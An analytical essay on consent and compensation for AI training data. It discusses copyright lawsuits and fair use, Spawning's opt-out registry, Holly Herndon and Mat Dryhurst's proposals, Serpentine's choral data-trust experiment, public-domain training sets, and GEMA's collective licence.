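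Researchers also have a stake in fair use. Lee (2025), a law professor who testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the Bartz and Kadrey rulings, traces the use of huge, varied datasets to universities in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*. Academics there discovered that models improved when trained on more data, much of it copyrighted. A strict licensing rule might have stopped them before any company had a product to sell. Still, the argument from access is weaker for commercial models than for research. Free data does not give a small developer Google's computing power, and a judge can treat a university's experiment differently from a paid service when weighing the purpose of the use.

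The people who sue want a way to make companies negotiate, which Spawning never had. EFF dismisses the lawsuits as "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations", but artists lacked that leverage when Stability AI agreed to honour their refusals. If it had broken that promise, they would have had no obvious penalty to threaten it with. Anthropic, by contrast, was facing a trial and paid $1.5 billion. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records of what it trained on, whereas the artists in Spawning's registry had to take Stability AI's word that it had removed their work.

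Lawsuits are slow, and they favour artists who have registered their work. Orrick threw out McKernan's and Ortiz's original copyright claims because they had not registered the works, which American law generally requires before an American artist can sue. According to *What AI Will Do to Art*, a 2026 profile in The Atlantic, Dryhurst and Herndon seemed more irritated by artists who rejected any deal with the technology industry than by the companies. That does not mean they oppose lawsuits, since many end in a deal.

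### Analysis: three possible legal outcomes

Dryhurst has not explained how his position would fare under different rulings. Each likely outcome would favour a different part of it.

If training is fair use, consent in the United States would depend largely on goodwill. Site owners could still use passwords, contracts and software that blocks crawlers, but a developer who had lawfully obtained a public picture could ignore its maker's refusal. Dryhurst would get two things he wants: small developers could train open models, and nobody would have to ask first. But Spawning's history gives little reason to rely on goodwill. The Atlantic reports that the company shut down in 2025, after receiving at least two billion opt-out requests. Dryhurst told the magazine that AI companies were "justifiably uneasy" about relying on standards from "small groups of people who may disappear in a year or two".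 According to the article, he and Herndon came to think it was "a bit naive" to hope that a start-up, rather than something like government enforcement, could solve the copyright problem. He told Meier in 2026 that holding AI companies accountable was "ideally the role of democratic governments".

If training needs a licence, honouring opt-outs is not enough, because developers also need permission from everyone who hasn't opted out. At five cents an image, licensing the 2.3 billion images behind Stable Diffusion would have cost $115 million, more than Stability AI had raised by early 2023, and an illustrator with 500 of those images would have received $25. A new developer couldn't afford that total and $25 wouldn't help the illustrator, which is roughly what Dryhurst fears from copyright. Yet permissive IP would be most valuable under this rule, because developers without much money would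 depend on people who grant permission in advance, as he and Herndon do with their own data.

**If the law allows training unless the owner refuses**, a registry becomes a means of compliance. Developers would check it for the same reason telemarketers check a do-not-call list. A public body could maintain it, which would address the companies' worry that a small group running it might disappear. This is close to the European rule and to the system Spawning tried to build by agreement. It also matches how Dryhurst described Spawning's purpose in 2025. He told Chiou that consent and licensing were so complicated that it "would be nice" to let people opt out, if only to leave room for many kinds of market. Such a law would give refusals the legal force they lacked in 2022, but it would also make permanent an approach he had defended as a stopgap.

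## How would creators share control of data and the income from it?

A registry can keep an illustrator's pictures out of a model, but it does not pay her or give her a say in what developers build. In 2024 Herndon and Dryhurst proposed a way to do both, which Herndon described to Obrist on behalf of the pair. Developers would train a base model on public-domain works, then fine-tune it (train it further) on smaller, more specific datasets that belong to individuals or groups, who could earn from their contributions. The base model already produces passable faces and trees, so a few dozen drawings may be enough to teach it how one illustrator draws them.

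Splitting the training this way greatly reduces the number of people a developer has to find and pay. The first layer needs no licenses, and the second might involve one illustrator or one choir instead of the owners of 2.3 billion images. It also directs the money to the people with the strongest claim to it, those whose work a user has asked for. According to Artnet News' *Why Artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst Want Us to Stop Minimizing*, users would do the fine-tuning with copyrighted work, and subscription fees would pay whoever made it. The couple did not offer a formula for dividing the fees, so somebody would have to decide what each illustrator is owed when a subscriber blends two illustrators' styles on top of a base model that contributes most of the result.

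### Four arrangements

Suppose a developer wants this illustrator's 500 drawings. In a marketplace, she names a price and the developer pays it or goes elsewhere. Under collective licensing, she joins a society that licenses her drawings along with other members' work at a standard rate and sends her a share of the income. In a data trust, a steward manages the drawings for her and the other contributors, and may refuse a buyer or let researchers use them for free. If she gives the drawings to a public-domain commons, anyone may train on them without owing her anything.

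Spawning built a public-domain commons and announced a marketplace. The Serpentine gallery in London experimented with a data trust for an exhibition by Herndon and Dryhurst. None of these projects is collective licensing, and there is little evidence that Dryhurst supports it. He told Artnet News that a model was better understood as a "collective accomplishment", which could pay out profits or bounties to the group behind it. That concerns who should profit, but a licensing society also needs the authority to grant permission for all its members. He told Smith, in *The Call at the Serpentine*, that there was a lot to explore in "common ownership of data and models", but members of a licensing society still own their works separately.

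### Holly+

Holly+, the model of Herndon's voice released in 2021, is the simplest test of these ideas because it has only one contributor. Dryhurst told Obrist that the open access and the 50-50 profit split were new, though the voice model itself was not. If a producer makes €2,000 profit on a song in Herndon's voice, Herndon gets €1,000. The producer knows the terms in advance, and someone who sings through the model for fun owes nothing. Dryhurst said that several artists had since taken a similar approach. In 2023, for example, the Canadian singer Grimes offered to split royalties equally on successful songs made with an AI version of her voice.

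The arrangement suits a well-known singer. People choose Holly+ because it is Herndon's voice, so half the profit is a plausible price. The arrangement offers little guidance on how to divide money among hundreds of people whose voices a listener can't tell apart. It also depends on producers to report what they earn.

### The Call

The Call tested the harder case, in which many people contribute data. For this exhibition, which ran at Serpentine from October 2024 to February 2025, Herndon and Dryhurst wrote a songbook and recorded 15 community choirs around the UK singing from it. Serpentine's *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* lists 483 recordings, about 240 gigabytes of data. Researchers at IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers at Stability AI helped the couple train choral models on the recordings.

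Before the exhibition, Jebb (2024) reported in *London's Serpentine Galleries calls for artists and institutions to become ‘stewards’* that Serpentine wanted to use the project to test a data trust and a new job, the data trustee. Herndon and Dryhurst composed the songs and made the recordings. According to Serpentine's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*, the trust experiment's leaders were Victoria Ivanova and Eva Jäger of the gallery's technology team and Jennifer Ding, an outside researcher who acted as the singers' data steward.

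*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes the legal design. British law gives singers rights over recordings of their own performances, separate from the copyright in the song. A performance rights agreement pooled those rights so that an intermediary could set terms for later users, including credit, security and pay. A recording of a single voice can identify the singer, which makes it personal data, so soloists could also sign a mandate for the intermediary to exercise their data protection rights. The intermediary was a team of Serpentine curators, legal experts and Ding, acting through a company that could sign and enforce contracts.

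Herndon told Obrist that the choirs would govern the terms on which others used the dataset. In practice, the intermediary consulted them. Ding held open meetings on Zoom to explain how training works, and the team then ran a survey and a vote to guide its negotiations with developers. Under the licence Serpentine (2025) published in January, anyone who wants to use the recordings commercially must write to Serpentine, which can agree, refuse or add conditions. The licence does not mention a vote by the choirs. Serpentine's agreement with the singers may oblige it to follow their preferences, but they seem closer to people it represents than to owners of the data.

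Serpentine called what it had built a "trusted data intermediary" and put the word "trust" in quotation marks in the title of its *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025). It was probably not a trust in the legal sense, which would put the trustee under a strict duty to act for the members. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* explains that such trusts need clear rights over data, which a trustee must be able to exercise on the members' behalf. Serpentine's summary, *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, names participatory decision-making and legal constraints as particular challenges. Dryhurst told Smith that he and his collaborators were still working out whether a trust was the best framework. He thought art was a good place to find out because failure would do less harm there than with health data.

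### What the singers wanted

Ding and colleagues write that the survey drew over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs. That would be more than 1,500 responses, but they also describe "hundreds of choristers", so the figure of over 100 may have been the total for all the choirs. Only 4 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but over 25 per cent were uncomfortable with people outside the project training one. Over 92 per cent were interested in credit for their choir and 34 per cent in credit for themselves. Many also disliked hearing their singing called "data", which some found "dehumanising".

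The gap between 4 and 25 per cent is the most useful finding for Dryhurst's argument, because it shows that a singer may welcome one user and reject another who would do the same thing with the same recording. A single opt-in or opt-out doesn't allow for that choice. Ding and colleagues take the gap as a sign that transparency reduces distrust. That may be right, but the singers had also met Herndon and Dryhurst, had sung their songs and knew what the model was for. The survey did not compare singers who received more information with singers who received less, so it can't separate the effect of transparency from that of familiarity.

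The licence vote used Polis, software that groups people by how similarly they vote on short statements. The team supplied 20 statements about possible users and uses. Thirty-seven people cast over 700 votes and fell into three groups, one fairly permissive and two opposed to public sharing and commercial use. Ninety per cent agreed to share the dataset with users who followed the licence. Around 80 per cent were interested in non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and released their own work on the same terms.

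Ninety per cent of 37 is about 33 people, a small share of the singers, and the people who vote on licence terms are probably those who care most about them. Low turnout matters more here than in an ordinary opinion poll because the vote helped set terms for everyone, including those who did not take part. Collective governance is supposed to spare individuals the work of guarding their own data, but it still requires some of them to take part in decisions.

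The licence largely follows the vote. It allows non-commercial artistic, educational, research and private use. Users may not extract a soloist's voice from the dataset, and anyone who publishes a model trained on the recordings must credit the choirs and forbid commercial use of the model. A user who breaks the terms automatically loses the licence and must delete the recordings. The deletion clause does not cover models already trained on them, the same gap that troubled critics of Spawning's opt-outs. Under another clause, the licence does not restrict anything the law already allows without permission. If a court decides that training on such recordings needs no permission, the choirs' main protection will be control over who gets a copy.

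The singers gained some control, but their preferences left little room for income. They ruled out commercial use unless Serpentine agrees to a separate deal, which excluded most of the people who might pay. If a company paid £10,000 for a commercial licence, an equal split would give each choir £667, or about £17 per singer in a choir of 40. Few people would join a choir for that amount, and money does not seem to have attracted these singers. New Exhibitions advertised a final public recording session in January 2025, at which audience members paid £15 to sing for the dataset. At another session that June, singers had to sign an agreement intended to let them keep their rights, according to SXSW London's *Holly Herndon Ai Choral Dataset Recording, with London Contemporary voices*. Herndon and Dryhurst returned to group singing in Starmirror, an exhibition that opened in Berlin in 2025 and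 went to Düsseldorf in 2026.

### Source.Plus and Public Diffusion

Spawning worked on the first layer of the proposal, the public-domain base. In May 2024, Spawning's *Announcing Source.Plus* introduced a site where developers could search and download nearly 40 million images. All were in the public domain or carried a CC0 notice, by which an owner waives every right the law allows them to waive. That October, *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) described a training set drawn from the collection. All four authors worked at Spawning, but Dryhurst was not one of them.

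The team had gathered 38 million images. Museums, galleries, libraries and archives supplied 23.1 million, Wikimedia Commons 11.3 million, and iNaturalist, where people post photographs of plants and animals, 3.2 million. The team filtered out duplicates, small pictures and offensive material, then dropped the half that a scoring model rated least attractive, which left 12.4 million. None of the collected images had a web address in the Do Not Train Registry. By comparison, Hugging Face had found refusals for 25.4 per cent of the addresses in CC3M, a widely used set of captioned web images.

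The dataset avoids most copyright problems, but public-domain status does not prove that anyone consented. Many of the makers died long before anyone could ask them. Contributors to iNaturalist did choose CC0, though some may have expected their pictures to be used in field guides, not to train image generators. Open Future's *Source.plus* (2024) praised the site as the first collection to offer an opt-out, which goes further than copyright requires and fits Dryhurst's argument from respect. Anyone can also flag a picture for any reason, including privacy or bias. The picture is hidden at once, and after a review it is either restored or replaced with a similar one from the remaining 25 million. A public log records each change. Meyer and colleagues call these mechanisms "community-driven", but the community can only raise objections, and an institution makes the final decision, as it did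 with the choirs.

Even this dataset relied on a model trained without clear consent. Spawning captioned every picture with Florence-2, a Microsoft model that Meyer and colleagues say was trained on copyrighted material. They knew of no captioning model trained only on public-domain works. They worried that Florence-2 might label an old painting with the name of a living artist with a similar style, and that a new model trained on that caption would then imitate the artist. To reduce the risk, they removed the names of artists who were still alive after 1954.

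It is less clear whether such a dataset can support a competitive model. LAION-5B is about 470 times as large. Meyer and colleagues write that 12.4 million pictures are enough to train a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt, but they publish no results from one. Artwrld's *Spawning's Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst on How to Build Humane AI* described Public Diffusion, Spawning's image generator trained only on public-domain material, as close to release. The best evidence that the approach can work comes from CommonCanvas, a model that Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues trained in 2023 on roughly 70 million Creative Commons images. Human judges rated it about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, but image generators have improved a great deal since then, and CommonCanvas had nearly six times as many pictures as Spawning's set.

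The age of public-domain collections may be a bigger problem than their size. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that these collections contain too much old and Western material and so are less useful for contemporary subjects. A model trained on thousands of engravings of horses and few pictures of electric scooters will draw scooters badly. Fine-tuning can fill such gaps, but the second layer then has to cover the modern world as well as one artist's style. That takes many more pictures from many more owners, which makes the proposal somewhat less simple.

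Spawning also planned to let artists set their own prices for "premium collections" on Source.Plus, and to donate to museums and libraries when developers downloaded works those institutions had published. Spawning closed in 2025, the year after it announced these plans, so there was little time to find out whether artists could earn anything from the marketplace. It would also have competed with the free collection of 12 million pictures on the same site. The better a model can do with those pictures, the less reason a developer has to buy more, except from artists whose style customers ask for by name.

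### GEMA's licence and bargaining power

GEMA, which already collects royalties in Germany for about 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers, published a collective licence for generative AI in September 2024. Under the licence, a developer would pay 30 per cent of its net income from the service, and rights holders would also share in later income from the generated music. Unlike Holly+, the licence covers a whole repertoire, so a developer can make one agreement instead of thousands, and songwriters do not have to be famous to be included.

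A percentage of income also suits a new company better than a fixed price for each work, because the company pays little until it earns something. But the sums can be small. A service with €10 million in net income would owe €3 million, or €30 for each GEMA member if they all received the same, which would not make up for the work a composer loses as commissions decline. Dividing the money according to how often people play each song would give successful songwriters more and most of the others less.

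Unlike the choirs and Spawning's artists, GEMA has the means to make a developer negotiate. It can sue on behalf of its members, and in November 2025 a Munich court ruled for it against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. A licensing society is strongest when developers cannot easily do without the repertoire it controls.

Labour organisation gives creators a different kind of power, because workers can withhold what an employer needs next week, while an owner can withhold only existing works, for which a developer may have plenty of substitutes. When Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, they won a rule that studios could not require them to use AI, along with limits on using it to undermine their pay and credit. A share in a dataset would not have won them these protections, because the dispute was about how studios would use the finished tools.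 Striking is harder for the illustrator, who works alone for many clients, and American competition law generally stops freelancers from agreeing prices among themselves. It would be even harder for the choirs, since a company that dislikes Serpentine's terms can pay another choir to sing.
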